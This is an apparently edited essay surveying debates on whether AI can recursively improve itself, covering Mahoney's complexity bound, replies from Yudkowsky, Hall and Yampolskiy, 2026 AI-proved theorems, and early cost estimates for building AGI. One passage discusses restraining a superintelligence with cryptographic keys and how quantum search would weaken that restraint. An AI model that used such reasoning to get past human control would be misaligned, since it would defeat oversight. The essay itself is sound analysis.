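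3. Q improves on P if both have the goal G and, roughly speaking, Q gets a higher score in the same time.
4. An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which improves on the one before.
5. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program if every program in such a sequence outputs the next one when it receives the special input −1.

Mahoney had written a program like this, which he called "rather trivial". For example, suppose the score is the size of the number printed, and the kth program prints k times its input t. Given −1, it instead prints a copy of itself with k + 1 in place of k. Each program scores higher than the one before, and this continues indefinitely, but nobody would call any of them intelligent.

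The limit on such a sequence follows from how little it takes to specify the nth program. One needs only the first program, the number n, and a short routine that runs each program to get the next and stops at the nth. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity and c for the length of the routine, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Besides the constant, the program's complexity has therefore grown by at most about 30 bits after a billion generations and 332 bits after 10¹⁰⁰ generations.

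Mahoney estimated that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that learns 10⁹ bits. A child learns that much in a couple of decades by taking in data, whereas a closed sequence of programs, which takes in none, would need at least 2 to the power of 990 million generations to gain as much.

The bound applies only to a closed system, and Mahoney chose his definition of self-improvement to fit that. An SL4 member called Denis objected that a program that rewrites itself is not really different from one that changes its data. Mahoney agreed and admitted that, under the paper's definitions, self-improvement was the same as getting better results from a longer run. He then proposed that true self-improvement must use no information that was unavailable at the start. This excluded machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development, but he still counted books about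 how to write books and computers that help to design faster computers as self-improvement.

Nearly all of today's AI comes from machine learning, so the closed definition leaves out the systems whose self-improvement people now worry about. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, definitions of "recursive self-improvement" range from any feedback between a model's abilities and the making of better models to only feedback above some threshold of strength. None of these definitions requires the system to be cut off from new information.

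### Complexity and ability

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, accepted that a closed system can't raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, but denied that it needs to do so to improve itself. He supposed that the laws of physics fit into 500 bits. A program of that length could then, with enough time and memory, produce the entire universe, including every civilisation in it. The universe would have a complexity of 500 bits, and the Earth alone would have far more, because its description would also have to specify where in the universe to find it. Random noise has the highest complexity, so a program that absorbs a large file of random bits becomes more complex without getting better at anything.

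Better programs can also be simpler. A table of a hundred measured positions of a thrown ball takes more bits than the formula for a parabola, and the formula predicts the next position better.

Yudkowsky disputed the claim that an agent able to build a smarter one must already be that smart. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, Einstein's mother must have been a remarkable physicist.

Complexity does limit ability at some tasks. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. A program can solve it for all programs up to a certain size only if its own complexity is at least about that size. Yudkowsky stressed that this is an upper limit on ability. He wrote that he would be shocked to death if a Turing machine with 500 states (a measure of its size) could solve the problem for every machine with up to 50. Readers soon pointed out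 that such a machine exists. It needs only enough information to work out the longest time that any of those smaller machines runs before stopping. It can then run any of them for that long, and one that is still going will never stop.

Nobody knows how to find that information, or how to check it if someone supplies it. So a few hundred bits could make a program vastly more powerful, but thinking alone may never produce them. Observing the world wouldn't produce those bits either, so this doesn't support the case for new data. Yudkowsky argued that an observer would have to trust some source of answers without being able to confirm that it was right.

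In 2006, Shane Legg proved a related result about prediction, which Mahoney cited on the AGI list in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, a slightly longer program can run it and print the opposite of each prediction. The first program will get every digit of that sequence wrong. Therefore, no predictor can learn every sequence that is a little more complex than itself. But the proof constructs the sequence only to defeat one particular predictor, and a program could fail on it and still predict everything anyone cares about.

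### Unused inferences and unread data

The biggest omission in Mahoney's measure is time. In October 2008 Denis described self-improvement as a search for programs that do the same work with less time and memory. A program that improves itself this way gains no complexity, but it may do in an hour what used to take a century.

The argument reappeared on Twitter years later. As *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes it, intelligence is the ability to predict the world, and predicting more of the world means expressing more of its complexity. A more intelligent program would then need to be more complex than its predecessor could make it.

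One reply on LessWrong used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as an example. A version that will play one training game and a version that will play 10²⁰ differ only in the few characters of source code that set the number of games, so their complexity is almost identical. After training, however, the first plays terribly and the second plays superbly. The second would also take too long to train for anyone who wants to play it today.

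AlphaZero is also close to the model Mahoney had asked for. DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games, and it became stronger than any human player. It used random numbers, but these contained no information about Go. Mahoney could still object that the rules supplied an outside test of who had won, and that AlphaZero improved at Go without ever changing its method of learning.

The same reply listed three things an AI can still do. It can draw inferences from what it already knows, since nobody who learns the axioms of mathematics immediately knows every theorem. It can read data it has access to but has not yet examined. It can also carry out plans in parallel by running more copies of itself. McCabe had made the last point on SL4, observing that a billion PCs are not much more complex than one but can do far more. If the PCs are identical, the added complexity is the 30 bits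 needed to write the number a billion.

The reply also accepted that Mahoney's kind of argument contains some truth. If someone flips a coin and hides it, neither an AI nor any successor it designs can deduce how it landed. Facts about the world that don't follow from known facts have to come from observation. This limits a sealed program, but McCabe had already noted that real devices take in a huge amount of complex data, which in his view made the question moot.

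### Testing for greater intelligence

Mahoney's second argument, which doesn't depend on complexity, is that an agent can't reliably improve itself unless it knows whether its successor is better. He doubted that an agent could judge a mind superior to its own.

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on AI safety at Oxford, answered on SL4 that simple models could already improve themselves without evolution, and that there were rough ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He conceded that nobody had connected the two. Mahoney doubted both claims. He argued that agents that start with an artificial handicap and remove it can never exceed the level they would have had without it. He also objected that proposed tests of superhuman intelligence, such as winning an election or making a hit film, rely on the judgement of voters or audiences, who are collectively more intelligent than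 any candidate or director.

Mahoney then suggested a better kind of test, using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. His examples included factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, proving theorems, and writing a shorter program that outputs a given copy of Wikipedia. But he objected that nobody has proved such problems are hard, and that people only think so because many have tried and failed. Solving one therefore shows only that the solver is slightly more intelligent than the group that failed. He also thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

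That last objection is weak in practice, because multiplying two large primes is quick and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The lack of a proof matters to someone who wants a guarantee of endless improvement, but an engineer doesn't need a proof to find out whether the new program is better than the old one.

### What the theorems of 2026 add

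AI-proved theorems are an unusually clean test of these arguments, because a theorem follows from axioms everybody already has. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he had worked on it for about six weeks with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and reviewers confirmed that it adds no unproven assumptions.

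By Mahoney's measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contain almost no new information. A short program could list every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the hypothesis. The proof's complexity is at most the length of that program, which needs only the axioms, the statement and a few routines. By the same measure, mathematicians have learned almost nothing since they wrote down their axioms, even though they have searched for this proof for 167 years.

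The conclusion surprised few of them, since most had long assumed that the hypothesis was true. An earlier result was more surprising because it disproved a conjecture that most experts had believed for decades. Paul Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than that, and a refinement by the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin gives at least n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of n. The disproof required only reasoning from known axioms.

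Some of the inferences people had missed were combinations of familiar ideas. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that this proof used many things people "had toyed with" but never put together. The longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked very different to him at first glance.

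Readers may since have found an unused inference in an AI's own work. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed what looks like a new lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates while reading a November paper from OpenAI on matrix multiplication. Researchers had sought bounds of this kind since the early 1970s. The bound was an intermediate step in the paper, and OpenAI hadn't announced it. The paper's Lean version doesn't fully cover this step.

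The Riemann proof also counts against the claim that only an equally intelligent judge can test an intelligent agent. The programs that checked the proof could not have found it, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it. Mahoney fell back on the argument that a solver is only slightly ahead of the people who failed, but the people who failed to find this proof include most of the leading number theorists since 1859.

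Claude had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Alpöge suggested which directions to explore, so this was not a program improving itself without outside information. But no text that Claude had read contained the proof, so the information already available must have been enough. The proof also didn't make Claude any better at designing AI. Yudkowsky, whose reaction appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. Proofs are the easiest case for Mahoney's question about tests because a machine can check them completely, which it can't do for most of what people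 want from a more intelligent program.

### Why earlier learning programs stalled

Past failures, as well as the mathematical bound, gave reason to doubt self-improving software. Programmers had tried to write it for fifty years, and their programs always stopped improving. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote on nanotechnology, analysed this record in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He reported that many AI researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

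The best-known examples were AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM started from elementary set theory and rediscovered numbers and primes, then stopped producing interesting concepts. It made new concepts by changing short programs. Small changes to a program of only a few lines often produce something meaningful. As the programs grew longer, the number of possible changes rose and the share of useful ones fell, so the search found less and less. Hall found the same limit in genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection.

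A more general argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learner generalise from a limited number of examples. A program with weak assumptions can in principle learn anything, but too slowly for problems of realistic size. Strong assumptions make learning fast but confine it to problems that fit them. If every usable learner needs strong assumptions, every usable learner is limited in what it can learn.

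The way animals learn seems to support this. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they could never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they had. People learn fastest as children and then slow down, and no individual has ever become more intelligent in a runaway loop.

Hall thought evolution was a counterexample. Evolution also searches by variation and builds larger structures as it goes, so by the same argument it should have stalled at single-celled life, as AM did at elementary arithmetic. Because it didn't, he reasoned, there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows.

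He was persuaded by an argument about science. An individual scientist can be stuck with the wrong assumptions for life, but a scientific community contains people with different assumptions, some of which eventually fit the facts. He saw no upper bound on what such a community can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build a community of such machines, so he concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that learning must stall, but it doesn't answer Mahoney's claim about closed systems, because science gets new information from experiments.

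Hall also argued that if unlimited feedback needs a community of machines as able as research scientists, a takeoff will start later and go more slowly than people imagined. Few optimists shared this conclusion. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. That forecast now looks wrong, since mathematics and coding are among the things AI does best.

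*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a simpler way for self-improvement to stall. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can also process its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The compiler stops improving because it only gets faster at applying the same optimisations and never discovers a new one.

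Yampolskiy's survey lists many other possible obstacles. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavior, such as acting intelligently. A change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker. Undetected bugs could build up over generations until the system fails. A program may also become too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works.

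These obstacles vary widely in strength. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and Yampolskiy notes that a designer can avoid it by working with programs built for a purpose. The growth of hidden errors looks more serious, because a system that relies on tests will miss any error the tests don't catch. The weakest obstacle is a proof by contradiction, which says that if a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, then it could solve the problem after all, by rewriting itself first. This repeats Mahoney's "already that smart" argument, and it treats a program that needs a million years of rewriting as equal to one that answers immediately.

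Yampolskiy also suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems that reach it will shorten their code to gain speed, until they arrive at the smallest program with that level of ability. Their complexity would then fall as they got better, which fits poorly with using complexity to measure progress.

### Searches that no computer can finish

Even a very powerful machine could not find all of the valuable unused inferences by trying every possibility, as Omohundro (2014) explains in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, used a version of Lloyd's estimate for the visible universe, 10¹²² operations so far, or about 2⁴⁰⁵. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 bits, so at one operation per string the universe would by now have tried about one in 3 × 10²⁸ of them.

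He thought this was good news for people who want to restrain a superintelligence, because it could not guess a 500-bit key. He was wrong to say that the limit holds even if the universe is one large quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the number of possibilities. For 500 bits that is about 2²⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵, steps, far below 10¹²². By the same reckoning, a key would have to be longer than about 810 bits to be out of reach of quantum search.

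The limit also applies only to blind search. A code may have a weakness that makes guessing unnecessary, and no one has proved that the codes in common use don't. Even at one bit per line, the Riemann proof would be 17 million bits long, and a search through every string of that length could not finish in any universe. Alpöge and Claude found the proof because mathematics has structure that can guide a search.

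### The floor under matrix multiplication

Some problems require a minimum amount of computation, however clever the method. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of such a minimum for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and later methods brought the exponent down to 2.371. Alman and Li (2026) described what was known just before the latest results. The only proven minimum for the exponent was 2, which is obvious because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers suspected that 2 was achievable.

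OpenAI's October paper shows that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25), and its paper of 24 November gives a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, which covers methods without division. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts from circuits that check lists for duplicates. With an exponent below 9/4, many of these circuits could be compressed into one, by more than the task allows. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. Kasanmascheff also reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. This contradicts OpenAI's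 result, and the Lean version is a strong reason to prefer OpenAI's.

For n = 10,000, the different exponents give these numbers of multiplications, if one ignores constant factors:

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications | Gain over schoolbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10¹² | 1 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 6 |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ | 330 |
| OpenAI's limit, November 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
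| The limit many had hoped for | 2 | 10⁸ | 10,000 |

The largest possible gain for matrices of this size is about a thousandfold, a tenth of what the optimists had hoped for. The maximum gain rises with matrix size, to about 32,000-fold at n = 1,000,000.

According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, the proof also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. At n = 10,000, this means no method can use less than 1/2,000 as many multiplications as the schoolbook method. For small matrices, the lower bound is far below what anyone has achieved. It is 12 for 4-by-4 matrices, while the schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, Strassen's uses 49, and a method for complex numbers found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in 2025 uses 48.

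These gains are mostly theoretical. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out that the exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, while actual speed also depends on constant factors, memory access and hardware design. The methods with the lowest exponents tend to have such large constants that nobody uses them.

### What such floors imply for AI

The theorem limits one route to better AI, which is to multiply the same matrices exactly with fewer arithmetic operations. It doesn't limit how much an AI can achieve with each multiplication. Intelligence may not even require exact matrix multiplication, since brains, as far as anybody knows, don't do it. Designers can use smaller matrices, skip zero entries, accept approximate answers, or replace the operation with something else. They can also build faster chips.

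Other results from complexity theory are similarly narrow. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that they mainly concern methods that solve every instance of a problem as the instances grow. A problem can be hard in that sense even if many of its instances are easy. Mahoney had given an example on SL4: deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero is a famously hard problem, but if the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, the answer is obviously no.

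Another reply is that an AI doesn't need to solve hard problems perfectly to outdo people, who can't solve them perfectly either. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that the argument from hardness leaves out constant factors, the option of buying more resources, and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence could bring disproportionately better results. For example, a company whose forecasts are 1% better than its rivals' might win most of the trades. Whether such advantages lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly further improvements get harder, and complexity theory doesn't determine that rate.

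Some tasks will probably stay out of reach. An anonymous commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, accepted the usual objections but warned that many problems are hard in practice and that there are theoretical reasons for this. Predicting chaotic systems may be one such problem. Small errors grow exponentially in these systems, so better data and faster computers help very little. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only ten days.

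## How early AGI researchers counted the cost of hardware, software and knowledge

People on the lists disagreed about what it would cost to build the first machine able to start an intelligence explosion, and which part would be expensive. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI researchers mainly lacked computing power. Goertzel and several others thought a few dozen people with the right design could build it within years, on computers they could already buy. Mahoney counted the costs of hardware, software and human knowledge separately and thought the total was far beyond a small team.

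### Turing's sixty programmers

In one of the earliest estimates, nearly all of the cost was programming. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked what a computer would need in order to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He didn't think it would have to be faster, because the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. As for storage, he would have been surprised if the task took more than 10⁹ binary digits, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. But somebody had to write those digits. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might do the job in fifty years:

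60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

That comes to 3,000 person-years, assuming nobody took a day off and "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At 250 working days a year, the same team would need 67 years.

Turing proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He expected educating the program to take about as much work as educating a human child. The first child machine would probably be poor, but the experimenter could try another and see whether it learned better. This should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

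Teaching also takes time, because a pupil can receive information only at a limited rate. Turing pointed out that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can convey at most one bit with each. At one reward or punishment a second, 10⁹ bits would take 32 years. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well.

### Moravec's million-fold shortfall

By the mid-1970s, AI had made less progress than its founders expected. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976), then a graduate student at Stanford, blamed a lack of computing power. He calculated that computers were about a million times too slow, and thought this shortage had distorted the whole field.

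Moravec based one of his comparisons on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated its signal to the brain as a million-pixel image, renewed ten times a second. He estimated that the visual system is deep enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 full-image operations per second. The PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, took about 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He acknowledged that a clever program might cut the work by a factor of ten by skipping parts of the picture.

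The other comparison used the whole brain. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second, the brain generates up to 40 trillion bits a second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 generated at most about ten million. The ratio is four million, but this overstates the brain's advantage, since neurons typically fire far less often than a thousand times a second.

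Moravec compared AI with flight. He said steam-powered aircraft failed for lack of power, and that with enough power even a shingle will fly. He thought brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, so researchers were spending their careers looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist. A fast computer would let them try the crude methods first and improve on whichever worked.

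So he argued for more computing power partly because it would save researchers time in writing software. A program in a convenient language such as Lisp might run 10 to 100 times more slowly than one in hand-written machine code, but it took much less time to write. With more computing power, researchers could accept the slower program.

Moravec also estimated the cost of human-equivalent hardware. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 then cost about $1,000, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would bring the cost down to a million dollars by 1986. His price chart showed a steadier fall of tenfold every five years. At that rate, the cost would not have reached a million dollars until 1991.

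### From the retina to the brain

By 1998 Moravec had twenty more years of robot vision to calibrate against. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it unusually well and had programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

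10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, matching it would take 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling from the retina to the brain by volume, which multiplies the retina's figure by 100,000. He gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the figure by 1,000 and give 10¹² instructions a second. Retinal neurons are small and have short connections, which is a reason to prefer volume, but the choice changes the result a hundredfold.

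Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

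The memory estimate was 10¹⁴ bytes, assuming one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). That is one byte of memory for each instruction per second, about the same ratio as in computers of the time.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person when people were so plentiful. He thought the important date was when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough, which he expected in the 2020s. He wrote on the website Edge that the brain was equal to about a million PCs of the time. A million-fold gain takes 20 doublings. That is 20 years at one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, or 30 years at one every 18 months.

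This kind of forecast tolerates large errors. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power were a hundred times too low, the predicted date would move back by less than seven doubling times. But the forecast only predicts when the hardware will be available, not the software, unless having the hardware leads to the software.

Moravec had some evidence that faster computers reduced the need for hand-coded knowledge. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about ten million instructions a second, programs for reading printed text relied on letter shapes that programmers had described by hand. When computers became ten times faster, programs appeared that learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training once and copy the result to every robot.

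More computing could also replace some of the understanding. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of several hundred neurons. Simulating every neuron would take more computing, possibly a lot more, but nobody would have to find out what the groups do. With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain, he wrote, the remaining work would be "merely instrumentally- and computationally-daunting".

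### Kurzweil's separate dates for hardware and software

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later studied how much computing the brain does, treats Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions as the classic forecasts based on brain-equivalent hardware. Kurzweil, however, dated software separately. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected a personal computer to match the brain's processing by about 2020 but human-level AI to arrive in 2029.

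The gap reflects different rates of progress. On the website Edge, Kurzweil estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, while software developers' productivity was doubling about every six years. At those rates, a dollar would buy about a thousand times as much computing power after a decade, but developers would be only about three times as productive.

He based the six-year figure on his own experience. He wrote that three or four of his staff could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year, 25 years before. That is roughly one person-year of work instead of twelve, which implies that productivity doubled about every seven years. This is close to his estimate, but it rests on one employer's impression. He also cited speech recognition, where $5,000 bought a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985 and $50 now bought 100,000 words. Faster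 computers account for much of that gain, so it isn't good evidence about programmers' productivity.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and planned to get the methods of intelligence from the brain itself. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound, and a speech recogniser that used his models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. To go from a dozen to 300 in that time, the number of modelled regions would have to double every six or seven years. This assumes that the other regions are no harder to model, but hearing is among the better understood functions, and Goertzel objected that nobody understood the regions responsible for higher thought at all.

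### Hanson's question about fast AI

Hanson had worked in AI for ten years before he turned to economics, and the experience had led him to expect slow progress from hand-written programs. In November 2007 he was preparing an article for *IEEE Spectrum* magazine's special issue on the singularity. He guessed that whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it, would come first if it became feasible within a century. Many people on the lists expected AI sooner than that, so he asked them for the best analyses supporting fast progress without emulation. He wanted arguments that ought to convince a wide academic audience, regardless of what had convinced the list members.

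Yudkowsky replied by asking Hanson for a single case in which people first reproduced a biological ability by copying the biology at a low level, without understanding how it worked. Cars don't imitate the biochemistry of horses, and sonar doesn't imitate that of bats. He wrote that in 1890 it would have been easy to imagine a flying machine that looked and flew like a bird, and hard to imagine any other kind. He thought emulation appealed to people for the same reason, because it let them picture future AI while intelligence remained a mystery. He stressed that his argument was about whether emulation or AI would come first, and that it gave no reason to expect AI soon.

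Hanson (2007) argued in *What best evidence for fast AI?* that engineers often copy complicated things they don't understand when they only want the same output from the same input, as when they move old programs to new computers, record music or reproduce other companies' devices. He argued that cars and bridges are different because they are not attempts to reproduce a computation. But he admitted that he knew of no important case where engineers had copied a biological system this way, and that this should give people pause.

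Hanson's examples are good, but they rely on understanding at some level. An engineer can run an old program on a new machine without knowing what the program does because somebody has specified exactly what each of the old processor's instructions does. The equivalent for a brain would be an accurate model of each type of neuron and synapse. Moravec had also listed this as a requirement, and nobody had such models.

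Richard Loosemore argued that progress had been slow because researchers misunderstood the problem. He thought that an intelligent system probably depends on mechanisms that have no visible connection to its overall behaviour. If so, nobody can design such a system by reasoning backwards from what it should do. Researchers would have to start from what psychologists know about human thinking, build many variants and test which ones work. He said that AI researchers were mathematicians at heart and had an almost theological aversion to working this way. He thought human-level AGI might arrive within a decade if enough of them changed their minds.

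Neither argument included a calculation that Hanson could compare with his estimate for emulation. If Loosemore was right, no such calculation was possible, because nobody can know how many experiments are needed until one succeeds.

### Small teams with a design

Others who put design first did give numbers. In December 2001, Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who posted to the lists, announced a company to develop general intelligence software. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) looked for investors and programmers, who needed no experience in AI because the field was so new. A year later, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) looked for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles and offered mostly shares and satisfaction in return.

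By early 2006, Voss expected AGI in less than ten years, and his own company projected three to six (Voss, 2006). He wrote that no fundamental technology still had to be invented. In a later essay, *The Secret is Out*, he called the small size of his team by far the biggest challenge. He said he had work ready for about 50 more people, who would finish it in 18 to 24 months.

Goertzel's company Webmind employed 45 people on AGI research at the end of the 1990s and closed in 2001. He and some colleagues then designed a successor called Novamente in their spare time. Goertzel (2007) reported that in early 2007 the project had three full-time people and its software was perhaps 40% complete. He guessed that AGI could arrive by 2020 through computer science, or within five years if Novamente got enough money and everything went right. He thought that waiting for neuroscientists to explain the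 brain would take until about 2040.

In *what would it take to move rapidly*, published in October 2010, Goertzel (2010) set out a full budget for a team of 33. It would include ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five people working on robots and five on a virtual world. The rest would be administrators, testers and managers, including Goertzel himself. At $130,000 each, staff would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million in a cheaper American city, $35 million in Silicon Valley, and perhaps as little as $10 million outside the United States.

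The budget shows how little he thought hardware mattered, since computers and the office together take up at most a seventh of it. He expected the money to produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly a small child's abilities in a virtual world or a robot, which he would then teach and study. He thought building it might take three to eight years.

| Estimate | People | Years | Person-years |
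|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, writing an adult mind by hand | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Goertzel, an AGI toddler | 33 | 5 | 165 |
| Voss, finishing his company's AGI | about 50 more | 1.5 to 2 | 75 to 100 |

Goertzel and Voss, like Turing, preferred the child machine. Their totals were much smaller than his because they expected their systems to learn most of their knowledge, so programmers would only have to write the learner.

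Goertzel's dates depended on somebody paying for the work. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which covered that year's Singularity Summit, he recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he had seven years left, but that the ten years had always assumed people really tried. This forecast is hard to refute because the money never came. The best evidence against it is Webmind. If the company kept 45 researchers for three years, its work came to about 135 person-years, not much less than he asked for in 2010. Goertzel considered that work valuable, partly because it showed him what not to do.

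His estimates of how much work remained also barely changed. In early 2007 he said the software was about 40% complete. In 2010 he again said maybe 40%, depending on how one measured, though this was for a design with a new name. He explained that his team had mostly built what paying customers wanted, and that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities.

In June 2008 Ed Porter, a member of the AGI list, wrote that $33,000 would buy a computer with 126 gigabytes of memory, enough for a toy AGI, and that $850,000 would buy one that could support much better demonstrations. Porter had concluded in 1970 that human-level AI would need terabytes of fast memory, and he argued that earlier forecasts had failed because nobody had the right hardware. He thought researchers now also had good explanations of how to perform almost every mental function. Loosemore, another member of the list, answered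 that people had made the same claim every year since 1970, each time because they believed it would work. He asked whether Porter had ever calculated the number of concepts in a human brain or of experiences in a lifetime. It was a fair question, but Loosemore hadn't supported his own ten-year forecast with such numbers either.

### Mahoney's estimate of April 2008

Mahoney did use such numbers in his estimate, which came from a discussion on the AGI list two months earlier. He started with the cost of copying a brain, counting 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, each storing one bit. A brain takes about a tenth of a second to respond, so a machine would have to process every synapse ten times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations a second.

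This is far more memory than people seem to use. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated from memory experiments that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits. (He is not Rolf Landauer, the physicist Moravec had cited in 1976, whose limit concerns the heat from erasing information.) By Mahoney's count, the brain has a million synapses for every bit remembered. He suggested that it needs so many because neurons are slow. For example, the brain finds small spots in an image using huge numbers of nearly identical circuits, one for each place. A fast computer could store one circuit and apply it to each place in turn.

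For that reason, Mahoney expected a shortcut. He wanted a machine to do the work people get paid for, which doesn't require copying a brain. He worked on text compression, which depends on predicting what comes next. His experience suggested that modelling a gigabyte of text, about as much as a person takes in over a lifetime, needs at least 10¹² bits of memory. Using all of that memory ten times a second takes 10¹³ operations a second, a thousandth of what copying the brain would take.

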